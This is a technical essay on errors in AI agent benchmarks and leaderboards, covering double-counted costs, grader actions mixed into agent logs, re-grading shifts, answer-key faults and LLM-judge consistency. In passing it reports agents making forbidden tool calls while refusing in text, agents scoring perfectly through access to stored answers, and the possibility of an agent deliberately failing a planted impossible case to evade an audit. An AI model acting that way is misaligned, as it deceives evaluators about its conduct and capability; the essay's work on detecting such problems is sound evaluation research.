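Few evaluation programs publish the counts needed to compute these bounds. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited the code of 50 popular repositories for training or evaluating models and found that none reports, alongside its headline score, how many episodes failed, errored or were skipped. The repositories were chosen by category, and all of them compute a publishable number themselves, so the audit doesn't give a rate for agent research in general.

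The repositories also differ in how a failure affects the average. FastChat, the code behind the leaderboards MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, marks an unparseable judge reply with −1 and removes those rows before averaging, which shrinks the sample. The coding tool aider counts a crashed test as a failure and keeps it in the denominator, which lowers the score.

On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, two scaffolds running the same GPT-4o model differed by 15.6 points. One submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and the other submitted none for 4. When Masters and colleagues scored only the submitted patches, the gap fell to 13.3 points. Which figure is fairer depends on why the patches are missing. A missing patch is a failure if the agent gave up but not if its container crashed, and the score alone doesn't show which happened.

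Their remedy is the *rollout card* ("rollout" is another word for an episode), a bundle published with the score. It contains the full record of each episode, the rule that turned the records into a score, and a *drops manifest*, which lists the fields and rows the rule read, the filters it applied and the information it discarded. Researchers can use old records kept this way to answer new questions. In the released data of one safety benchmark, GAP, Masters and colleagues found 4,855 responses labelled safe based on their text. In 1,002 of them (20.6%), the agent had made a forbidden tool call, nearly always while refusing in writing.

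### Costs counted twice

HAL plots accuracy against cost, so an error in either can change which agents look worthwhile. Its harness logs model calls with a tracing library that writes one entry, called a *span*, for each operation. When a scaffold calls a model through a wrapper, the library can write a parent span for the wrapper and a child span for the provider's client, both with the same response and token counts. HAL summed tokens over all spans, so it counted these calls twice.

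In 70 of 134 runs the reported usage was exactly double the true figure, and in 46 it was correct. The difference depended on the software path between scaffold and provider. Doubling every figure would have left the agents' relative costs unchanged, but doubling only some can reverse comparisons. Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks for \$10 and agent B solves 52% for \$15. Either is a reasonable choice, since A is cheaper and B solves more tasks. If only A's cost is doubled, A appears to cost \$20 and looks worse than B on both cost and success rate.

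Before the correction notices, HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline* listed the cost of Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning as \$149.98, but recomputing the cost of the run from its logs gave \$74.99. No range check would have caught the error, because the listed cost was close to the \$150.15 given for the older Claude Opus 4.

Liu proposes adding up only *root spans*, those with no parent, or removing duplicates by the response identifier. The harness should also print a multiplier,

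$$m = \frac{\text{usage over all spans}}{\text{usage over root spans}},$$

because a value of exactly 2 is easy to recognise as a bug. Double counting isn't peculiar to HAL. Among 37 discrepancies between reporting rules, Masters and colleagues list a single request that one convention records as 260,421 tokens and another as 130,213, because the first counts cached text twice. They also found that one coding scaffold charges for every retry of a task while a sister project charges only for the last. The invariant settles that question, since a retry is a distinct call that somebody paid for. Converting tokens to dollars also requires the price list and the date, which *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends publishing.

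### The grader's actions in the agent's record

The function that executes actions in TAU-bench's environment also appends each one to a list. To compute a reward, the grader resets the database and runs the reference solution through the same function, which adds the reference actions to the list too. HAL then stored the whole list as the agent's actions.

Liu compared the list of actions in each of 2,334 public airline records with the tool calls in the raw model logs and found the grader's actions in 68% of the records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the list contained the complete reference solution. Anyone who counted actions in these files, or trained a model on them, would have credited the agent with work it never did.

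The replay invariant can reveal when the grader's actions have been stored with the agent's. Suppose an agent fails because it forgets to cancel a reservation. If the stored list also contains the grader's cancellation, replaying it ends in the right state and returns a pass, which contradicts the recorded failure. Among records whose reference solution has at least two ordinary actions, replaying the stored list reproduced the recorded reward in only 70% of cases. Agreement rose to 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions. Because 8% still disagreed, a failed replay is best treated as a reason to inspect the record. Some environments don't behave the same way twice, and the test will raise false alarms in those.

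Such an archive is hard to clean afterwards because the grader's actions usually, but not always, come last. Liu's first audit counted an episode as graded only if the list ended with the reference solution. That rule missed 73 Generalist episodes in which the harness had added the agent's closing message after the grader had run. Liu published a correction in November. A *provenance tag* naming the author of each action makes this guesswork unnecessary, and running the reference solution in a separate copy of the environment prevents the two sets of actions from being mixed.

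The problem also limits a wider proposal by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators must read trajectories as well as scores, and that logs should include the grader's input, rubric and decision. That advice is sound, but following it puts more of the grader's material in the log, which makes the tags more important. A rollout card also depends on the tags, because it would have preserved HAL's mixed lists as they were.

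### Re-grading old episodes with new code

Benchmarks revise their graders while old results stay on the leaderboard. τ²-bench has a command that re-grades saved trajectories so that old and new entries can be judged by the same standard. Liu ran this command on public files under four versions of the grading code, varying the code and the task data independently.

The revision of the banking tasks was careful, but it still changed the rankings. The release notes included a warning that scores from before and after the change were not comparable. The new code turned some failures into passes and, in Liu's re-grade, no passes into failures. It reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

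An earlier release had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, and its notes listed the fixes without any warning about comparability. Re-grading four older files flipped 77 of 800 verdicts (9.6%). Because verdicts flipped in both directions, the scores moved less than the verdicts did, by between −7 and +2.5 points per model, but the changes still reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

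The telecom tasks were mis-scored for a different reason. Some trajectories come from a "solo mode", in which the agent works without a simulated customer and uses the customer's tools itself. The re-grading command detected this mode by checking for one agent name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with another name, so the command rebuilt their environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to those tools returned a "not found" message. Because an earlier change had made replay lenient to keep old files scorable, the command printed a warning for each of these calls and continued. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17, and the command reported them as ordinary results. A companion file with the recognised name kept its recorded score, which shows that the name check caused the drop.

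Liu proposes comparing each tool's replayed answer with the recorded one and aborting when too many differ. Each score should also come with the versions of the grader and task data that produced it, and each re-grade with a list of the verdicts it changed. τ²-bench has already published before-and-after tables for banking, and its version 2.0 results have a separate tab. For version 2.1 of its tasks, Terminal-Bench (2026) published average accuracy under both versions and a breakdown by task. The largest gain was 12.1%. Nine of the tasks had needed attention because their external dependencies had changed since the benchmark was built, so pinning the grader's code alone would not have kept the scores stable.

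Two graders can disagree without either having a bug. τ-bench normally compares the final database with the expected one, but a grader can instead compare the agent's tool calls with the reference calls. Masters and colleagues found that switching between these rules on saved trajectories moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the simpler tasks in HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA (multiple-choice science questions), changes to the scoring code moved scores by at most 1.0 points.

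### Replacing the judge model

Switching an LLM judge to a new model version changes the grader. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the candidate answers fixed and changed only the judge, using four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model.

Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring judges on the examples where both gave readable answers. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters reliably improved accuracy, and only on two datasets. On one of these, the adversarial set LLMBar, accuracy rose from 0.463 to 0.617. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a significant difference. The newer judges also remained inconsistent. The latest MiniMax release changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the two answers swapped places.

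Replacing one MiniMax release with another as judge could change many verdicts, even though Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the releases. They used McNemar's test, which compares the number of examples that only the old judge got right, $b$, with the number that only the new judge got right, $c$. Over $N$ examples, accuracy changes by $(c - b)/N$, but when a verdict is a choice between two answers, the share of verdicts that changed is $(b + c)/N$. If $b$ and $c$ were both 40 on LLMBar's 419 examples, accuracy would be unchanged although 19% of the verdicts had flipped. Those flips could favour one of the systems under comparison. Grading the same saved answers with both judges and publishing the changed verdicts would show whether they do, though it would require some extra calls.

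Missing records can make a change in accuracy impossible to explain. In a further experiment, two judges debated each pair of answers over several rounds. When a small Qwen3 model debated a much stronger one, accuracy rose by up to 0.317 between the first round and the final decision. Some of this improvement may come from replacing default votes with real ones rather than from deliberation, because the software recorded an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A and kept the previous verdict when a later reply was unreadable. It stored neither the raw replies nor which ones had failed to parse, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement this explains without running the debates again. Yang and colleagues therefore call the result only suggestive and ask future reports to include the raw outputs, the parser's success rate and its fallback rule.

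### Leaderboards as rough guides

Liu accepts that leaderboards remain useful as rough guides despite these errors, since none of the errors changes which generation of models is stronger. Independent evidence also supports not relying on small differences in score. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that neighbouring agents in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests. Each of HAL's airline scores comes from one run of 50 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. HAL's own description of the benchmark, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, reports known faults in 24 of those tasks. If a re-grade swaps a few neighbouring agents, it matters little to a reader who already takes these limits into account.

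The defence is much weaker for the other errors. Random noise shrinks as results accumulate, but the ungraded episodes lowered the Generalist's scores in run after run, so pooling nine models made a false conclusion look better supported. A doubled cost is also large enough to mislead someone who only wants a rough idea of which agent is affordable. HAL includes columns for scaffold and cost to support these comparisons.

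It is unknown how common such errors are elsewhere. Liu examined two leaderboards, and more errors are expected only because other benchmarks share the mechanisms behind these ones. They also grade runs only after they end, log calls in layers and keep old results when the grader changes. The findings themselves are well supported. Liu recomputed the HAL figures with independently written code, and HAL's maintainers reproduced all three HAL errors on their own archive.

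They did so within five weeks of Liu's report of 3 September 2026. HAL's pages now include notes that the cost overstatement varies between rows, that the Generalist's airline scores are lower bounds, and that users should strip the reference actions from the traces. By 3 November, the costs and scores had not changed, and the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports.

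Ordinary verification would not have found the errors. Every row of HAL's airline table was marked as reproduced by the HAL team, but running the same code again repeats the same mistakes. The correction notes also don't reach people who downloaded the traces earlier or copied a figure into a paper. Liu therefore recommends that each archive include a machine-readable errata file listing the known errors, the affected records and the rule for correcting them.

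## Test cases whose correct verdict is known in advance

The checks so far compare a verdict with other data the pipeline has saved, so they miss a grader that passes wrong answers if the harness records those passes consistently. An evaluator can also run the grader on *controls*, a few cases whose correct verdict is known in advance. For example, a solution that a person has confirmed to be correct must pass, and a blank page must fail. Any other verdict is a sign that something is broken.

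### Four controls

The *reference solution*, the stored answer or sequence of actions that a benchmark treats as correct, must pass. An empty submission must fail, and so must a solution with a deliberately planted fault. No agent should pass an *impossible case*, one whose stored answer no honest attempt could produce. When a verdict breaks one of these rules, the cause may lie in the grader, the task or the run.

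| Control | Right verdict | Possible fault in the grader | Possible fault in the task | Possible fault in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | It rejects a correct answer, perhaps over formatting | The reference is wrong, or the task has become unsolvable | A tool, website or dependency failed |
| Empty submission | Fail | It counts missing output as success | The success condition already holds at the start | Files from an earlier episode remained |
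| Broken solution | Fail | Its tests never exercise the fault | The task doesn't require the part that is broken | The harness graded the wrong file |
| Impossible case | Fail | It accepts anything | The answer is reasonable after all, or easy to guess | The agent had access to the stored answers |

In Barr and colleagues' terms for oracles, the reference solution tests completeness (the grader rejects no correct submission) and the other controls test soundness (it accepts no incorrect one). A handful of cases can't establish either property, but one genuine grader error disproves it. The empty submission also catches the grader described earlier that returns "pass" for every input, and the reference solution catches a grader that rejects everything.

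Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task to prove that the task is solvable and that the graders work, but a reference solution can pass even when the grader is faulty. In the Terminal-Bench audit mentioned earlier, the tests assumed a file path that the task never gave. Whoever writes the reference solution usually knows the path, so the solution passes despite the fault. A second solution, written by someone who has seen only the task description, would expose it. Choosing reference solutions at the edge of what the task allows also helps. In METR's misconfigured tasks, a solution that beat the stated score would have passed, but one that exactly reached it would have failed and revealed the mistake.

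Planted faults are most useful when they are close to correct. For example, if a program has to compute relu(x), which is x for positive numbers and 0 for all others, a program that always returns 0 will pass when every test input is negative. Even a good record on planted faults leaves a lot of doubt. If a grader misses a share $m$ of such faults, it catches all of $n$ independent ones with probability $(1-m)^n$, which stays above 5% until $m$ reaches roughly $3/n$. A grader that rejects all 20 broken solutions it is given could still miss about 14% of such faults in general. Agents may also make subtler mistakes than the ones people plant.

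### Controls applied to published benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, made controls of this sort part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They compiled it from a review of 17 benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. The checklist has two central conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark targets. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task:

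$$\text{ability} \iff \text{task solved} \iff \text{grader reports success}.$$

Developers should, among other checks, verify the stored answers, supply an automatic solver that completes each task, and look for odd patterns in pilot runs. An easy task that every agent fails may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on the hard tasks, there may be a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues applied the full list of checks to ten benchmarks and found faults in task validity in seven, in outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten.

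The best-known result comes from τ-bench (also written TAU-bench), where, as mentioned earlier, an agent can pass some tasks by leaving the database unchanged. In these tasks, customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. These tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38% on the airline set, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. On another 2% of airline tasks, the grader checks for a piece of database text anywhere in the reply, so an agent that prints the whole database passes those too.

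Leaving the database unchanged is the right outcome on these tasks, but the grader has no evidence that distinguishes a refusal from silence. It could require the agent to look up the ticket or to tell the customer why the change isn't possible. Failing that, the benchmark can publish the do-nothing score next to the others, so that readers know what an agent can score without acting. Comparing that score with GPT-4o's also needs some care, because an agent at 35% may have solved many tasks that a silent agent can't and lost points by granting the forbidden requests.

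Broken solutions would have exposed other faults on the list. KernelBench asks models to write fast programs for graphics chips, and its tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points. CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, includes an attack that makes a database pause. Its grader searched the log for the pause command without checking whether the database had executed it, which inflated performance by 32.5%. A control with the command somewhere it never runs would have passed when it should have failed.

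OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, had the opposite problem. Changes to websites since its release broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section and lowered a leading open-source agent's score on that section by 28 points. The reference solutions presumably worked when they were written, so this control has to run again before each evaluation.

### Wahi's impossible case

Because of an authoring mistake, one of the 47 cases in a contract-review suite run by Wahi required the agent to flag a single full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract gives that answer, yet some runs scored 47 out of 47. In those runs, the agent had access to the stored answers. In a clean environment, the same system passed 32 cases (68.1%). Across six suites, all runs with access to the answers scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

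Every agent should fail this case, so a pass points to a leak, even if the evaluator doesn't know how the leak works. The non-refundable tickets in τ-bench are different because an honest agent can give the right answer there by refusing.

Wahi now plants such cases on purpose and has a perfect score trigger an audit. Passing the impossible case would be a better trigger, since an agent that had seen only some of the answers could pass it and still score 90%. The stored answer must also be hard to guess, because an honest agent would often pass by chance if it were simply "violative" or "non-violative". The published average should exclude the case, because otherwise an honest agent could score at most 46 out of 47. If an optimiser rewrites prompts to raise the score, the case must be left out of the failures it is given to fix, or it may teach the agent to flag full stops.

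Passing a well-made impossible case is strong evidence of a problem, but failing it is only weak evidence that there is no problem. Wahi concedes that a selective agent could fail the case deliberately, though no agent has been seen doing this. Wahi's log contains only one alarm of this type, so the method's reliability is still unknown.

### SWE-Bench Pro and tests that are too strict

Test cases that are impossible by accident usually do harm by marking honest work as wrong. According to Anthropic, a 0% pass rate over many attempts by a frontier model most often means the task is broken. Stanford AI Lab distinguishes between ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as rejecting "\$4.00" because the stored answer is "4". A typical wrong key comes from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability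 Landscapes* (2026) points out that one question asks for a biotic factor (one involving living things) that affects population growth. The key gives "destruction of the ozone layer", even though "sudden reduction in the animal food resource" is also an option.

Coding benchmarks store tests instead of answers, and the tests can be wrong too. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

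An automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, software agents repeatedly inspected each task's code, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before reading the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

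The faults were of four main types. Some tests required implementation details that the prompt didn't specify. Some prompts omitted requirements that the hidden tests checked, and others pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Finally, some tests covered so little that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers flagged 9.4% of the benchmark for this last fault, and the agent review flagged about 4.1%.

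A reference solution would not reveal the overly strict tests. Each task comes from a real change to a software project, and the project's developers wrote the tests to validate that change, so the reference solution uses exactly the names and structures that the tests require. Independent correct solutions would reveal these tests, and the models' attempts that failed the tests are a readily available source of candidates.

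The pass rates themselves contain a hint that something odd was going on. Frontier models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the better score and the lower count of broken tasks are both right, then at least

$$80.3\% + 27.4\% - 100\% = 7.7\%$$

of the tasks are broken and were passed anyway. Tests with low coverage account for only 4.1% by the same count. The model therefore probably also passed some tasks whose tests demand unstated details, either by guessing what the developers had chosen or by remembering the original code.

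The 30% estimate could be too low or too high. Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in depth, and any broken ones among them would raise the figure. The reviewers also saw no unflagged tasks for comparison, so it is hard to tell how often they would have called a sound task broken.

### Re-scoring CORE-Bench

Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench left open how much of the improvement came from the grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the team that runs HAL, gives the missing intermediate score. With automatic grading, replacing the team's own scaffold with Claude Code raised the score 36 points, from 42% to 78%. Repairs to the grading then added 17 points, bringing it to 95%.

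The split might look different in the other order, but this can't be checked because the leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives no manually checked score for Opus 4.5 under the old scaffold. The scaffold's effect also varies by model, so it can't be subtracted from other results as a constant. Claude Code raised Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 47% but lowered Opus 4.1's by almost ten points.

Some of the grading faults came from a reasonable idea. To allow for small variations in the results, the team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval. For three runs with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual interval is

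$$\bar{x} \pm 4.30\, s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx \bar{x} \pm 5s.$$

If the code gives the same result every time, $s = 0$ and the interval shrinks to a single number, so the grader rejects an answer that differs only by rounding. The three original results all pass this grader, but a control that had rounded one of them would have failed.

Other tasks were so vague that an answer based on a valid reading counted as a failure. In total, the team checked and accepted the agent's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth because the paper's dataset was no longer online. The published counts contain a minor discrepancy of one task. Single-run scores on the leaderboard are multiples of 1/45, so 78% is 35 out of 45 tasks. Adding the eight accepted answers and removing the impossible task should give 43 out of 44, or 97.7%. But the post reports two remaining failures and the leaderboard shows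 95.5%, both consistent with 42 out of 44.

The bigger problem is that the review checked only failed answers. This can raise a score but never lower it, because wrong answers that the grader accepted stay in the total. The leaderboard also shows a manually validated score for only one entry. Comparing that entry's 95.5% with Sonnet 4.5's 62% under the same scaffold mixes two grading standards, so it is fairer to use the automatic score of 78%.

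### When every model disagrees with the key

Human review is expensive, so evaluators try to find suspicious answer keys automatically. One way is to look for questions on which several strong models agree with each other but disagree with the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint of 1 December in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, tried this on 5,406 MMLU questions with twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

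On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already found the key wrong on 34 of these. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, judged the key wrong on 29 and left six unresolved. In total, the key was wrong on 63 questions, and the models' shared answer was right on 61 of them. One of the remaining two had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose a third answer.

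So at least 91% of the alarms were justified. But the models were unanimous against only 34 of the 85 keys among these questions that MMLU-Redux had corrected. A reviewer who relied on unanimity would have missed the other 51.

It would be a mistake to carry the 91% over to other benchmarks. Let $\pi$ be the share of keys that are wrong. Let $a$ be the chance that all the models unite behind one other answer when the key is wrong, and $b$ the chance that they do so when the key is right. By Bayes' rule,

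$$P(\text{key wrong} \mid \text{models united against it}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\,b}.$$

The MMLU figures suggest that $a$ is about 0.4 and $\pi$ is at least 0.02. The probability is then 94% if the models all give the same wrong answer on one question in 2,000, and 45% if they do so on one in 100. The models' mistakes aren't independent. If they were, $b$ would be negligible, because twelve models that each err on a tenth of the questions would all err together on about one question in a trillion.

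*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured how often three models made the same mistakes on MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% after a shuffle that broke the link between questions. The paper therefore calls its 134 unanimous disagreements with the answer key only "candidates". *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between judges from different vendors and even between different kinds of judge. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' mistakes in 100 maths-tutoring items. Their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.755 to 0.781, but their agreement with the human consensus was only 0.524 to 0.597.

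*From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on harder questions, drawn from medicine. All twelve missed 107 of them, and on 94 of those at least eight models agreed on the same answer, which differed from the key. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the key, seeing the question, the options and the key but none of the models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined each objection. The objection survived on 59 of the 94 questions (63%), and on 45 the reviewer's own answer matched the one the models had agreed on.

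The audit included 60 questions that every model had solved, a good design choice that OpenAI's audit lacked. The published totals imply that this audit upheld objections to the key on at most six of them. Agreement among models on an answer that differs from the key is therefore clearly informative, but the audit upheld no objection on more than a third of the questions where this happened. Since the auditor is a language model, it may share the other models' mistakes and have upheld too many objections. The paper releases the flagged questions for clinicians to review, which is the right use of such a list. An evaluator who replaced each key with the models' answer would count the models' shared errors as correct.

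### Why grading faults matter more near the ceiling

Suppose that a grader rejects correct answers on a share $f$ of cases and never accepts a wrong one, and that an agent truly solves a share $t$. If the two are unrelated, the grader's fault accounts for this share of the recorded failures:

$$\frac{ft}{ft + (1 - t)}.$$

With $f = 5\%$, wrongly rejected solutions make up about 1% of the recorded failures of an agent that solves a fifth of the cases, 17% at four-fifths, and 49% at 95%. CORE-Bench followed this pattern. The best accuracy was around 20% when the team built it, and few people had reason to look closely at the failures. By the time Opus 4.5 had reached 78%, eight of its ten recorded failures were grader errors. The value of $f$ also does not stay constant. The HAL team observed that the new agent often solved tasks by correct methods that nobody had anticipated, and the grader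 rejected them.

The same faults also hide improvements between models. If one model solves 98% of cases and its successor 99%, the successor makes half as many mistakes. With $f = 5\%$, the scores are 93.1% and 94.05%, and recorded failures fall by only about a seventh. More accurate keys make smaller differences measurable. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which draws on official exams, found that its keys agreed across years in 99.91% of cases, so it treats differences below about a tenth of a percentage point as noise.

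The ceiling is $1 - f$, which can be far below 100%. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had physicists review problems, reference solutions and model answers from six benchmarks. Faults in the benchmarks accounted for most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists corrected the references and repaired or dropped flawed questions.

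Wrong answer keys often affect models' scores more than their rankings. When *From Small to Large* removed all 125 questions with surviving objections, every model gained two to three points and the order stayed the same, except that two tied models separated. Wrong keys matter little when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but they matter much more when claiming that models can't yet do something or when comparing two models that both get nearly everything right.

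## Verdicts that contradict their own explanations

Controls test a grader on a few prepared cases, but whenever an LLM judge explains a verdict, the verdict can be checked against the explanation, even if nobody knows the right answer. *Critique-verdict consistency* means that the written explanation supports the verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this for a single rubric item. The explanation for a "true" verdict must support every required part of the item, while the explanation for a "false" verdict need only identify one part that is missing or contradicted. An explanation too vague to justify its verdict counts as inconsistent.

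As with other contradictions, either the verdict or the explanation can be wrong. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares LLM judges with expert markers, describes two cases in which the judge correctly identified the student's key error in its explanation but still gave too high a score. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tests models as reviewers of hardware designs. One of them, Gemma 4, marked an XNOR circuit as correct, then wrote in its explanation, "This is XOR. The implementation is buggy." The verdict was right, since the circuit came from the set of designs without bugs.

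In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a research organisation, planned to use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks. In preliminary runs, its structured score frequently contradicted its reasoning, so they switched to Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't show the problem. They don't report how often the contradictions occurred. Opus 4.5 then tied for the lowest accuracy of the four judges on that benchmark, so a judge whose scores match its reasoning can still be a poor judge.

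### What code can check

Some contradictions are plain arithmetic. In a weighted rubric, each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative for faults, and the judge marks the criterion true or false. Let $T$ be the set of criteria marked true and $P$ the set of criteria with positive weights. Zhang and colleagues compute the total as

$$r = \frac{\sum_{k \in T} w_k}{\sum_{k \in P} w_k}.$$

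Only positive weights count in the denominator, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1. Here is an invented example for a medical answer.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to go to hospital | 5 | True | 5 |
| Asks what medicines the user takes | 3 | False | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | True | 2 |
| Recommends an unsafe dose | −4 | True | −4 |

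The total is 3/10 = 0.3. A judge that reports 0.7 has left out the penalty, and one that reports 0.5 has divided by the sum of all four weights, which is 6. Recomputing the total catches both mistakes, but it is simpler to let code add up the item verdicts and not ask the judge for a total. Zhang and colleagues do this when they train models. When they pick the best of several answers, however, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one number from 0 to 100, so there are no item verdicts from which to recompute it.

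Negative weights can also lead to a mistake that checking the arithmetic won't reveal. "True" on the last criterion means that the answer recommends an unsafe dose. Suppose the judge writes "the answer gives no dose" but marks the criterion true, to mean that the answer did well. The sum will be correct for those verdicts, but the score will be 0.4 too low. Zhang and colleagues include several examples in the judge's instructions to prevent this confusion.

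Code can also derive a verdict from a list. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) treats a mathematical proof as correct if the verifier's list of errors is empty, and as incorrect if the list contains a substantive issue. This prevents the verdict from contradicting the list, but the verifier's commentary may still describe an error that is missing from the list.

Quotations are nearly as easy to check. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) requires an exact quotation from the solution for each reported error, unless the complaint concerns the whole solution. A text search that ignores differences in spacing and line breaks will reveal any quotation the judge has invented or altered, but it doesn't show whether the quoted passage is wrong.

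The same limit applies to step numbers. A program can confirm that a trajectory has a step 14 and that step 14 contains the tool call the explanation mentions, but the judge may still have picked the wrong step. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge and human annotators assessed 664 rubric items and named the reasoning step that each item concerned. They agreed on 89.3% of the verdicts, but where both named a step, they named the same one only 80.7% of the time. Most of the disputed steps presumably existed, so looking them up would not have revealed the disagreement.

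### A second model as the reader

Checking whether "omits the main side effect" justifies a verdict of "false" requires interpreting the explanation. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, for this. They gave it the original answer, the rubric item, and the judge's explanation and verdict, and asked whether the explanation logically supported the verdict. The consistency score is the share of successfully audited explanation-verdict pairs that the model judged consistent.

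The audited judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, and GPT-OSS-20B. They graded two small models' answers to medical and scientific questions, and those models were being trained on the judges' scores. There were eight settings, one for each combination of judge, subject and trained model.

True/false verdicts were more consistent with their explanations than ratings from 0 to 10 in seven of the eight settings. This is unsurprising, since an explanation that lists one omission clearly supports "false" but could go with a 4, a 6 or an 8. To allow for this, the auditor was instructed to accept any rating that reasonably summarized the explanation, even if it would have graded differently. Ratings, however, were more repeatable in seven of eight settings, and they usually trained better models because they separated answers that true/false verdicts left tied.

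Zhang and colleagues also varied whether judges gave the verdict or the explanation first. Judges were more consistent when they gave the verdict first, again in seven of eight settings. If order made no difference and the settings were independent, verdict-first judging would be more consistent in at least seven of eight settings about 3.5% of the time. These settings share judges and questions, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

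Grading many criteria in one call sharply reduced the smaller judge's consistency but had mixed effects on GPT-OSS-20B. Evaluators who batch criteria to save money therefore have more reason to audit the explanations, at least with a small judge.

### Reasons before or after the score

Wahi found that a judge scored more accurately when it gave its rationale before the score. The judge rated software repositories from 1 to 5 and initially matched the reference score exactly on 25 of 54 (46.3%). After four rounds of changes to its instructions, it matched on 23 (42.6%). Wahi then moved the rationale ahead of the score without changing the wording of the rubric. Exact matches rose to 28 (51.9%), and the mean absolute error fell from 0.72 to 0.57.

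The gain is five repositories over the previous round, but only three over the original rubric. These are again single runs, mostly compared with a model's labels. *RTLReviewBench* provides firmer evidence. It tested three models, varying the order of the fields separately from the instruction to trace the circuit's logic. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average, with a significant gain for each model. Telling a model to trace the logic after it had committed to a verdict did not help. Wahi's fourth round, which added step-by-step verification but kept the score first, also did not improve results. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (Jia, Komma and colleagues, 2024) also found that models labelled dialogue quality more accurately when they analysed each dialogue before choosing a label.

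These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues because consistency and accuracy compare the score with different things. A language model writes from left to right, and each word depends on the words before it. Let $x$ be the case, $s$ the score and $e$ the explanation. The two orders are

$$\text{score first: } s \sim p(s \mid x),\quad e \sim p(e \mid x, s),$$
$$\text{reasons first: } e \sim p(e \mid x),\quad s \sim p(s \mid x, e).$$

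When a model gives its score before its explanation, the explanation can't influence the score. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) noted that the model then tends to write an explanation that matches the score. A wrong score therefore tends to come with an explanation that supports it. When the explanation comes first, the model can reason before scoring, but it can still give a score that doesn't follow from its reasoning.

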